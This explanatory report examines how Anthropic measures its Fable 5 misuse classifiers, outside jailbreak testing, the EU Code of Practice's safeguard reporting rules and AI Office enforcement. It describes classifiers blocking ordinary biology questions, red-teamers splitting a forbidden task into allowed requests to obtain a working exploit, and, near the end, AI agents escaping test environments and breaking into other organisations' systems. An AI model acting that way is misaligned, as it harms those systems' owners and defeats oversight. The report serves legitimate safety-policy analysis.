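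Anthropic has varied in how it uses the term "false positive". In June, it called blocks inside the margin false positives. In the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as uses the classifier "is not intended to block", and noted separately that the classifiers would still block some benign uses as a precaution. Read strictly, the later definition excludes deliberate blocks inside the margin.

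The margin also affects what counts as missed misuse. Anthropic classes a jailbreak that reaches only into the margin as minor, and it classed Amazon's bypass this way. The company could therefore treat blocking a harmless request in the margin as intended caution, and letting a request in the margin through as no real failure. Both judgements may be right in a given case, but outsiders could check them only if Anthropic published block rates for each of the four categories, with examples of where it drew the lines.

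### The August change to the biology filter

Fable 5's biology filter was even broader than its cybersecurity filter. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. On 7 August, it announced a narrower filter that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fable 5 would answer most everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a fallback model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5.

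The 85% drop applies only to biology fallbacks. Total Fable 5 fallbacks would have dropped by about 43% if biology had caused half of them, but by less than 9% if it had caused a tenth. Anthropic did not publish biology's share, so a reader can't use the August figure to update June's session rate.

Anthropic said much less about harmful requests. It said it had verified that the retrained classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but it gave no detection rate, and "generally" could mean 99% or 80% of the time.

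The omission matters more here than it would have at launch. A filter that blocks nearly all biology only has to recognise the subject, which is fairly easy. The narrower filter has to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones on the same subject, and attackers can disguise the difference. Better rules and training data may have kept detection from falling, but the 85% figure doesn't show whether they did.

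Anthropic must have tested whether the classifier still triggered. It could have run the old and new versions on the same set of requests and published the shares of harmful and dual-use requests that each caught, without revealing the requests.

### An outside test with exam questions

Outsiders cannot safely measure how well safeguards detect misuse without a supply of dangerous requests, but anyone with access to Fable 5 can measure how often it refuses harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, whose author is anonymous, tested the model on 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, 15 in each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

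| Subject | Questions blocked out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The 36% does not contradict Anthropic's figure of less than 5%. Half of the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, a far larger share than in most people's use of a chatbot. The safeguards blocked 43 of these questions (72%) and none of the others. If such questions made up 2% of a service's traffic and were blocked at the same rate, they would add 1.4 percentage points to the overall rate. If they made up 10%, they would add 7.2. A tester could have produced any overall rate from 0% to 100% by choosing different subjects from this table.

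The results for single subjects are more useful, even with only 15 questions in each. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. That would have been unlikely if it blocked less than about 80% of such questions. The biology result fits Anthropic's later admission that it had blocked almost all biology at launch, and it gives a clearer idea of a biology teacher's experience than a session average does.

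The author also stresses that the safeguards blocked school biology more often than virology. That comparison is weaker, because a gap at least as large as 15 to 11 would occur about 10% of the time even if the filter treated the two subjects alike. None of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics was blocked, which rules out only a false-refusal rate above roughly 6% for those subjects.

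A fixed set of questions also allows comparisons between systems. Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions, whereas 60% of the college chemistry questions were blocked here. The two sets of questions are not identical, but that is very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Each question ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a blocked question produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus. Anthropic has not made clear whether its session rate includes errors like these. The author also warns that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the results describe only the classifier in use during the test. The method would be easy to repeat after each change, but no larger replication with a named author appears to exist.

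Other early evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert wrote that the filters "appear quite sensitive", based on examples users had posted online. People post the blocks that surprise them, so such examples cannot be used to estimate how often blocks occur.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

One problem in the argument over Amazon's bypass was the lack of a shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Security specialists use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for software flaws, but there is no equivalent for jailbreaks. Anthropic therefore worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes.

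| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | existing tools can do the same | expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | how many targets or kinds of attack it works on | a single vulnerability | many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | how much effort a working attack takes once the attacker knows the technique | skilled prompting and many retries | success on the first or second try |
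| Discoverability | how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | already public |

The scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the level, for example when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

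Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. In its example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have scored high because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's bypass would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that it gave attackers nothing beyond existing tools. An official who suspected that it would work on harder targets too would score it higher. Applying the scale doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about capability gain, which a further test could measure.

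A developer could use the scale to publish how many jailbreaks it had confirmed at each level and how long each one stayed usable, instead of stating only whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak. For example, it might report twelve jailbreaks at CJS-1 and one at CJS-3 that stayed usable for nine days. Readers would learn far more from these figures, but they would still need to know how much effort testers had spent.

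The moving baseline makes sense for judging what one jailbreak adds to an attacker's options. But if several companies' models had the same weakness, each company could cite the others' models and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers could use any of them. The developer would also normally do the scoring, and the scale covers only cybersecurity.

### What Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1

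Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with more detailed evidence about its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the classifiers got the maximum score on a test of recall, the kind of detection figure missing from the August biology announcement. However, the figure still comes from a test set, and once a system gets the maximum score on a test, that test cannot show whether the next version is better.

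The company also improved its evidence on false refusals. It sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out sessions that were purely defensive. This measures false refusals better than counting everything blocked, but it depends on how accurately the language model classified the sessions, and Fable users may make different requests from users of the older models. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this defensive work than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5.

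Blocking fell partly because the policy changed. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's classifiers often blocked. Under the new rule, much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do would count as permitted use. Detection rates from June and September would therefore be based on different definitions of a harmful request.

Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, and that users will see fewer false positives than they did with Fable 5 at launch. Both can be true if the classifier has become more accurate or if Anthropic now counts fewer requests as harmful. The baseline also matters, because the June retraining made Fable 5 flag more harmless coding than it did at launch.

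Outside testers looked for ways past the new safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. By the earlier calculation, that rules out only rates above one universal jailbreak per 25 hours. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

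Trajectory Labs also found a problem that a recall test would miss. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allowed individually. Four sessions produced a working exploit, each with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own, so the gain to an attacker may have been small. But the classifiers could handle every request correctly under the policy and still let the model contribute to an attack.

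In its summary of the robustness tests, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that took an expert months to develop could fall short of that level. Anthropic did not assign severity levels to the testers' findings, so the system card, the first to use this scale, does not report how many findings fell at each lower level.

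Readers could easily mistake some other figures in the system card for the deployed system's false-refusal rate. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, sent without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused 0% and Fable 5 refused 0.01%. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so they measure only the models' own refusals. In the anonymous test, where the production classifiers were running, Fable 5 answered none of the 15 high-school biology questions.

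## What does the EU Code of Practice ask developers to report about safeguards?

Anthropic chose which figures to publish about Fable 5 and how to define them. Developers that offer advanced models in the EU also answer to a regulator, the AI Office, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out what they should tell it. The Code requires developers to test their safeguards against attack and report the results, but it sets no minimum performance for those safeguards. Most of what developers report goes only to the AI Office.

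### Legal standing and signatories

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks that come from those models' capabilities. The Code describes one way to meet this requirement, and signing it is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission says that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

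*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could still find that a signatory that followed the Code had not complied with the Act.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). Only the safety and security chapter, one of three, covers misuse safeguards. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The safety and security chapter is optional for companies that neither build nor plan to build the most advanced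 models, and the list does not show which of the smaller signatories accepted it.

### The standard that safeguards must meet

Signatories that offer the most advanced models must assess at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. The safeguard figures that developers publish mostly concern misuse in the first two categories.

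Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaking. Its examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on access. The chapter applies to models, not to the products built on them, but these examples show that classifiers running alongside a model count as safeguards.

The measure does not say how robust the safeguards must be. They have to keep the risk acceptable, and under Measure 4.1 the developer sets and justifies the criteria for what is acceptable. For the four named risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. It may add other metrics, but it does not have to include one for how well the safeguards work. A developer could therefore define precisely when a model becomes dangerous without setting a threshold for when its classifiers have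 become too weak.

When the developer applies its criteria, it must include a risk safety margin for uncertainty. The margin must account for the possibility that someone will get past the safeguards or switch them off. This differs from Anthropic's classifier safety margin, which is the harmless-looking requests it blocks on purpose. Blocking more requests can reduce the risk, but it does not measure the developer's uncertainty about the attacks that still get through.

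Appendix 3.3, on model evaluations, is more demanding. The more a developer relies on particular safeguards to judge risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test them. Anthropic considered Fable 5 too dangerous to release without safeguards, so its tests would have to be extensive. A company whose model could not help an attacker even without safeguards could do much less testing. The developer must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, how far people have already got past them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. It must also use state-of-the-art techniques, which Samwald and colleagues define as techniques that go beyond what providers already accept as best practice.

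### What goes into a Model Report

Before releasing a model, the developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe all the safeguards, explain how they meet the standard in Measure 5.1, and state their limitations. The report must also compare the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. This comparison matters because a lack of attacks may only mean the model was never dangerous.

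The developer must report the results of all evaluations relevant to the risk and explain how it ran and scored them, so a percentage alone, like many in public system cards, would not be enough. The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five examples help a reader understand what a test involved but show little about how well a classifier performs. If the classifier missed 20% of harmful requests, five random examples would include no misses about 33% of the time (0.8^5). If it missed 5%, they would include none 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and would need around 540 examples to estimate a detection rate of about 94% to within two percentage points.

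Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, including its safety margin, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the safety performance indicators used for self-driving cars, which attach a measured threshold to each claim, but the Code does not require the conditions to be measurable. A developer could write that its justification would fail if detection on a fixed test fell below 90%, or only that it would fail if the safeguards became much less effective.

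The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version straight away. The interim version must contain the justification but can leave out the description of the safeguards and the test results. The AI Office may therefore have the developer's conclusion without most of the evidence for about three weeks after release.

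### When the report has to change

Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined, for example after a serious incident or a near miss, or when one of the conditions it listed in advance occurs. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the developer must reassess the risk and finish the update before offering the changed model.

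It is less clear how this applies to a change in a classifier. Samwald and colleagues treat versions with different safeguards as different versions of a model, so a new filter could count as a change to the model. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it could have concluded that no update was required if it believed its original justification still held. Whether the justification still held depends largely on the detection rate, which Anthropic did not publish.

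Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one they have already assessed. The first exception does not mention safeguards by name, but an appendix lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails alongside the means of acting. A developer that had weakened its filters would therefore struggle to claim that nothing had changed.

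Frequent releases also make the six-month rule less important. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after 12 weeks and needed its own assessment. If Fable 5 was then no longer among Anthropic's most capable models, the company would not have to provide a six-monthly update on it, even if people were still using it.

### Monitoring and access for outside evaluators

Measure 3.5 requires developers to keep gathering information after release. It lists eleven methods they must consider, including bug bounties, user feedback, monitoring public forums, and collecting information about breaches of usage rules, but they do not have to adopt any particular one.

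The provisions on outside evaluators are firmer. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator could then ask both versions the same dangerous questions and measure how much help the safeguards remove. For example, if the less protected version gave useful answers to 80 of 100 questions and the public version to 4, the safeguards would have stopped 95% of the useful answers in that test.

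Evaluators can also publish what they find. If they follow the company's disclosure procedure and certain other rules, the company must not retaliate, and it can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. OpenAI's biology bounties, by contrast, require non-disclosure agreements. A company could probably run such a bounty alongside the access the Code requires, but the bounty would not replace independent evaluation if nobody could publish the results.

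Developers choose the evaluators using criteria that they write and publish. They also do not have to give evaluators access to a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate.

### Incidents and near misses

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an event that leads to an outcome such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a jailbreak alone does not count. The Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The first report is due two to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved, depending on the type of harm.

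Measure 9.2 requires a root cause analysis, including the inputs used and any failure or circumvention of the safeguards. The developer can leave it out of the first report but must add it to later reports when the information is available, and no later than 60 days after resolving the incident. The AI Office can therefore learn how an attacker got past the safeguards only after someone has been harmed.

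Reports of near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, would give earlier warning. The Code requires developers to pass on data about near misses only when they can reasonably connect them to a serious incident that did occur. For example, if a user got detailed instructions for growing a pathogen through a jailbreak, and the police arrested him before he started, the developer would not have to report the case separately. It could still have to update its Model Report if the case undermined the argument that the risk was acceptable. An earlier draft of the Code encouraged developers to report near misses separately.

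### What the AI Office gets and what the public gets

Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of their safeguards and evaluations and give them to the AI Office on request. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish much less. The table compares the two measures.

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | all of them, with their limitations; more detail on request | a high-level description |
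| Tests | all relevant results, methods and samples | a high-level description of the risk assessment results |
| Justification and safety margin | in detail | no specific requirement |
| Conditions that would undermine the justification | yes | no specific requirement |
| Permitted removals | only those required by national security law | material that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets |
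| Deadline | release, or up to 15 business days later | none |

Developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also leave it out if a model is about as safe as an earlier one. The system cards for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1 already contain more than a high-level description, so this measure is unlikely to lead developers to publish many new figures.

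Some secrecy is justified, for example about the working jailbreaks from OpenAI's bounties. But the Code lets developers withhold sensitive details without requiring them to publish less sensitive summary figures, such as red-team hours or the share of a private test set that a classifier caught.

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) would have required signatories to publish at least their Model Reports or similar documents, such as system cards, with sensitive passages removed. One proposed indicator set a deadline of five days after release. Providers had already objected to the first draft, saying that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The final Code includes neither the minimum requirement nor the deadline.

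### How the performance indicators disappeared

The second draft, published in December 2024, had three levels: broad commitments, more specific measures, and key performance indicators to track whether signatories were carrying them out. The drafters called the indicators preliminary and asked for comments. They proposed none for the commitment on safety mitigations itself, though the draft had related indicators in other parts. They said that, in general, indicators were missing because of a lack of time, not a final decision.

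| Proposed indicator | Target |
|---|---|
| Risk tiers with a description of safeguards, or a statement that none exist yet | 100% |
| Identified risks for which the Model Report compares risk with and without safeguards | 100% |
| Risks in the highest tiers monitored in at least three ways after release | 75% |
| Licensees reporting usable evidence about risks in the highest tiers | 50% |
| Bug bounties with clear success criteria and rewards | established |
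| Independent test results included in the Model Report | all |

These indicators measure whether a company has followed a procedure. A developer whose classifiers caught 20% of harmful requests could meet every target as easily as one whose classifiers caught 99%. The bug bounty indicator would have required clear success criteria, which would have made the results easier to interpret, but it would not have required developers to publish them.

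In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) dropped all the indicators. Its opening pages give no reason for this, but state that the drafters had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead and that indicators should not be expected in the final version.

Other documents suggest a reason. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) says that the chairs wanted to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as technology changes. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, describes a shift from prescriptive rules to results, with more room for providers to decide how to achieve them. The drafters also wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics, which companies can satisfy without reducing the risk. But they had already stated that principle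 in the second draft, next to the indicators, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

Some of the indicators' content remains in the Code. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* notes that the drafters moved some of the copyright indicators into the measures. Similarly, Measure 7.3 still includes the comparison of risk with and without safeguards.

The final Code is in some ways stricter about safeguards than the second draft. The second draft's commitment on mitigations required that they be state-of-the-art and proportionate to the risk, but did not mention resistance to attack. The third draft added a commitment to consider the mitigations' effectiveness and robustness, and the final Code requires tests under adversarial pressure and random samples from evaluations. But the second draft required a clear chain of reasoning from the evidence to each safety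 claim, while the final Code requires a "detailed justification", which leaves more room for a developer to present evidence without explaining which claim it supports.

### How the Code treats the four published figures

Red-team results are the only one of the four kinds of published figure that developers clearly have to report in some form.

| Figure | Status in the Code | Closest provision |
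|---|---|---|
| False-refusal rate | ignored as a figure | a recital favours safeguards that preserve beneficial uses |
| Classifier cost | ignored | developers must provide enough computing resources for managing risk |
| Bug bounties and red-teaming | bounties suggested; adversarial testing and relevant results required | Measures 3.5 and 7.3, Appendix 3.3 |
| Enforcement counts | not required; collecting related information suggested | Measure 3.5 |

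The recital on false refusals gives the example of reducing biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities. It treats this as progress in safety research and does not require anyone to measure it. The second draft encouraged developers to consider the benefits lost through their safeguards, but the final measure on safeguards leaves that out. The omission is understandable in a code about systemic risk, but it means that a developer could report a very high detection rate without mentioning that its classifiers refused too many ordinary requests to realistically stay in use, as Anthropic's early prototype did by refusing 44% of them.

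The Code is even less concerned with how much computing classifiers use. Measure 8.2 requires developers to give the people responsible for managing risk adequate computing resources, but a developer could meet it without working out what share of its computing goes to classifiers.

Whether the Code asks developers to report bug bounty results depends on when the bounty takes place and what it tests. Samwald and colleagues count red-teaming and other adversarial testing as methods of model evaluation, so the results of a bounty on a model's safeguards before release would very probably belong in the Model Report. After release, bounties are only one form of monitoring that the Code suggests, though a serious finding could require the developer to update the report. The Code's cybersecurity appendix also calls for bounties, but these test the company's public-facing software to help prevent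 model theft, and may reveal nothing about jailbreaks.

The Code does not mention counts of banned accounts. It suggests that developers collect information about breaches of usage rules, which could lead a company to analyse its bans, but the company would not have to report a total. Such totals reveal little, so the omission is minor. A breakdown of bans for seeking help with weapons would be more useful, and the AI Office might obtain one if a developer cited its enforcement as a reason to consider the risk acceptable.

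The Code also doesn't require developers to report a detection rate on live traffic. The closest requirement, in Appendix 3.3, is to take into account the extent to which people have bypassed the safeguards. A developer could meet it by describing known jailbreaks, without estimating how many it had missed.

### A classifier claim that could be tested

Suppose a developer claims that its classifiers keep the risk of biological misuse acceptably low. All the numbers in this example are invented.

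The developer explains that an attacker would need dozens of answers, and that it considers the risk acceptable if the classifiers catch at least 80% of harmful requests. It lists every route to the model and confirms that the classifiers cover all of them. It tests the released version, at the thresholds used in the product, on 2,000 harmful requests kept out of the training data. The classifiers catch 1,880, or 94%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 93% to 95%.

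Real attackers may do better than the test. To allow for this, the developer assumes that the classifiers miss twice as large a share of harmful requests in use, and that they are running 98% of the time:

expected detection in use = (1 − 2 × share missed in the test) × share of time running

With 6% missed in the test, expected detection in use is 0.88 × 0.98, or about 86%. The two allowances that lower the estimate from 94% to 86% make up the risk safety margin, and the gap between 86% and the 80% limit leaves room for further decline. The same formula gives the condition that Measure 7.2 asks for. Expected detection in use falls to 80% when detection on the test falls to about 91%, so the developer states that its justification will no longer hold if the test result drops below about 91%. It repeats the test every month with new requests.

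It also reports that expert red-teamers spent 2,000 hours on the same version without finding a universal jailbreak, which rules out a discovery rate above about one per 670 hours. It gives test results for the model without classifiers to show how much of the protection comes from the classifiers.

The AI Office could dispute nearly every part of this. It might expect attackers to triple the share of missed requests, which would lower expected detection to about 80% and leave almost no margin. It might also object that 2,000 requests written by the developer's own staff are too similar to one another. These disagreements would be useful because a further test could help settle them.

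A much less detailed report could arguably satisfy the same text. The developer could write that it trains the model to refuse and filters inputs and outputs, that red-teaming found these measures robust, and that new attacks might still succeed. It could say that it used a conservative margin and that its justification would fail if the safeguards became materially less effective. As evidence, it could attach a test in which the classifiers blocked 50 out of 50 known jailbreaks, with five examples.

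The developer would then have written something under every heading the Code requires. But blocking 50 attacks out of 50 is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6% against attacks of the same kind, and it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new attacks. Nobody could tell when the safeguards had become "materially less effective", because the developer never said how effective they had been.

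The AI Office would have good grounds to object. A short, easy test is hardly state-of-the-art, and a model that depends heavily on its safeguards needs deeper testing. The Code also says its provisions should be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The developer could reply that there is no agreed standard for such tests and that it had followed common practice. The outcome would depend on the AI Office's expertise and on how it uses its powers to request information and issue guidance.

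### For and against flexible wording

The best argument for flexible wording is that safeguards change quickly. In the second draft, the drafters warned that a fixed set of mitigations could become outdated or even counterproductive. Anthropic's experience with classifiers supports this warning. A rule written in early 2025 might have required separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, because that was the leading design. Within a year, Anthropic had found that a classifier that reads both together withstood attacks better.

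Numerical targets can also distort what companies measure. If the Code required 95% detection, a developer could meet the target by choosing easier test requests. A single target would suit some models badly, because a company that lets people download a model cannot force them to keep its classifiers running.

The burden of reporting was another concern. Some commenters objected to the first draft's requirement that the Model Report match the documents a company used for its own decisions. According to the drafters, one concern was that legal departments might insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The drafters removed the requirement. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* argued more broadly for clear, practical and proportionate text, and warned that regulatory overreach could put signatories at a disadvantage.

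The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, however, argued in its comments to the AI Office that the third draft had moved further from the AI Act's commitment to transparency. Its complaint was about disclosure in general, but it also applies to safeguards. Developers decide what level of risk is acceptable, choose most of the tests and judge whether the results are good enough. Without a common measure, the AI Office will find it hard to compare what different companies call "sufficiently robust", and the public will have even less information.

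The arguments for flexibility are strong against prescribed designs and fixed targets, but weaker against a duty to report particular measurements. The Code could have required every developer that relies on classifiers to report its detection rate, its false-refusal rate at the same thresholds, and the hours and results of human red-teaming, without setting pass marks. Developers would still have been free to replace their classifiers with something better. Their figures would not have been directly comparable, because each company would have used its own test set, but a company reporting an 84% detection rate would at least have had to explain to the AI Office why it considered that enough.

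## What has the EU's AI Office asked for since enforcement began?

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first questions to developers later that month and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. The European Commission, which the Office is part of, has described the questions only in outline.

### The new powers

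Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer complies with the Act. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the Commission must state the purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough, the Commission can itself evaluate the model under Article 92. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August. They cover how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts.

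An evaluation under Article 92 may be more useful for testing a safeguard claim than a request for information. When the AI Office asks a developer for a detection rate, it gets the result of a test the developer designed. In an evaluation, the Office could send the deployed system its own set of dangerous requests, which the developer could not have trained its classifiers on.

The Commission can also demand corrective measures, restrict a model's availability in the EU and impose fines. The law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

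Evaluating these models takes specialist staff. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 new staff work on safety, the total would be 78, about half that number.

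The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The document also announces a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which an employee could use to tell the Office that a classifier performed worse than the company claimed.

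### The first requests, in August

The first requests probably went out on Monday, 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. The Mondaq analysis gives 29 August, which is too late, because Euractiv published an interview on 26 August (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers that week.

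Mätzler adds that the AI Office titled each document "Simple request for information", rather than making the request by formal decision. Accounts differ on when the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a simple request. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it doesn't answer that one. The Mondaq analysis lists ignoring any request as grounds for a fine.

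A misleading answer can also lead to a fine, so a figure in a reply is somewhat more credible than the same figure in a blog post. But the threat of a fine does little to discourage vague answers, which may be incomplete without being false.

The AI Office sent two sets of questions, one on safety and security and one on copyright and training data. The number of recipients is uncertain. Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, gives a total of more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, while Euractiv gives more than 30 for the copyright questions alone. Later figures from Virkkunen fit a total of roughly 30. She said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć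 nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

The Commission did not name any recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

She told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they act on safety recommendations from outside. The Commission also asked how developers monitor the use of their models after release. The table compares these topics with the five conditions a safeguard claim has to meet.

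| Condition | Closest question reported |
|---|---|
| The safeguards cover every route to the model | how developers prevent theft |
| They catch most harmful requests | none |
| Getting past them takes much time and skill | how much access outside evaluators get |
| The developer notices failures and fixes them | how developers monitor use and act on outside advice |
| The safeguards are usable enough to stay on | none |

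The actual questions may be more detailed than Virkkunen's description. For instance, the AI Office could have asked how much misuse the live classifiers had missed. But if it asked only a general question about monitoring, a developer could answer that automated systems and human reviewers look for abuse, which OpenAI and Anthropic already say in public. A more useful answer would state how many stored conversations the developer had rechecked and how much missed misuse it had found.

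The AI Office sent guidance on external evaluation along with the requests. Virkkunen said the models had become so advanced that evaluating them took great expertise and enough time. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which the Office published separately, reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. Such requirements matter because the Code of Practice lets developers choose their evaluators using criteria the developers write themselves.

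### Questions about agents that escaped their tests

The later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. In July, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI agent used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of its test environment and reach the internet. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* adds that Anthropic, apparently in response, reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

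On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the EU's inquiries into these incidents. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent both companies requests because it considered their voluntary documents insufficient. These may have been the August requests, since Virkkunen said they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring.

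The Commission definitely sent new questions on 6 November. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, a Portuguese newspaper article based on a briefing by Virkkunen in Lisbon, lists what it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had occurred, and which of them in Europe
- which models had caused them
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a Commission spokesperson added that officials had asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

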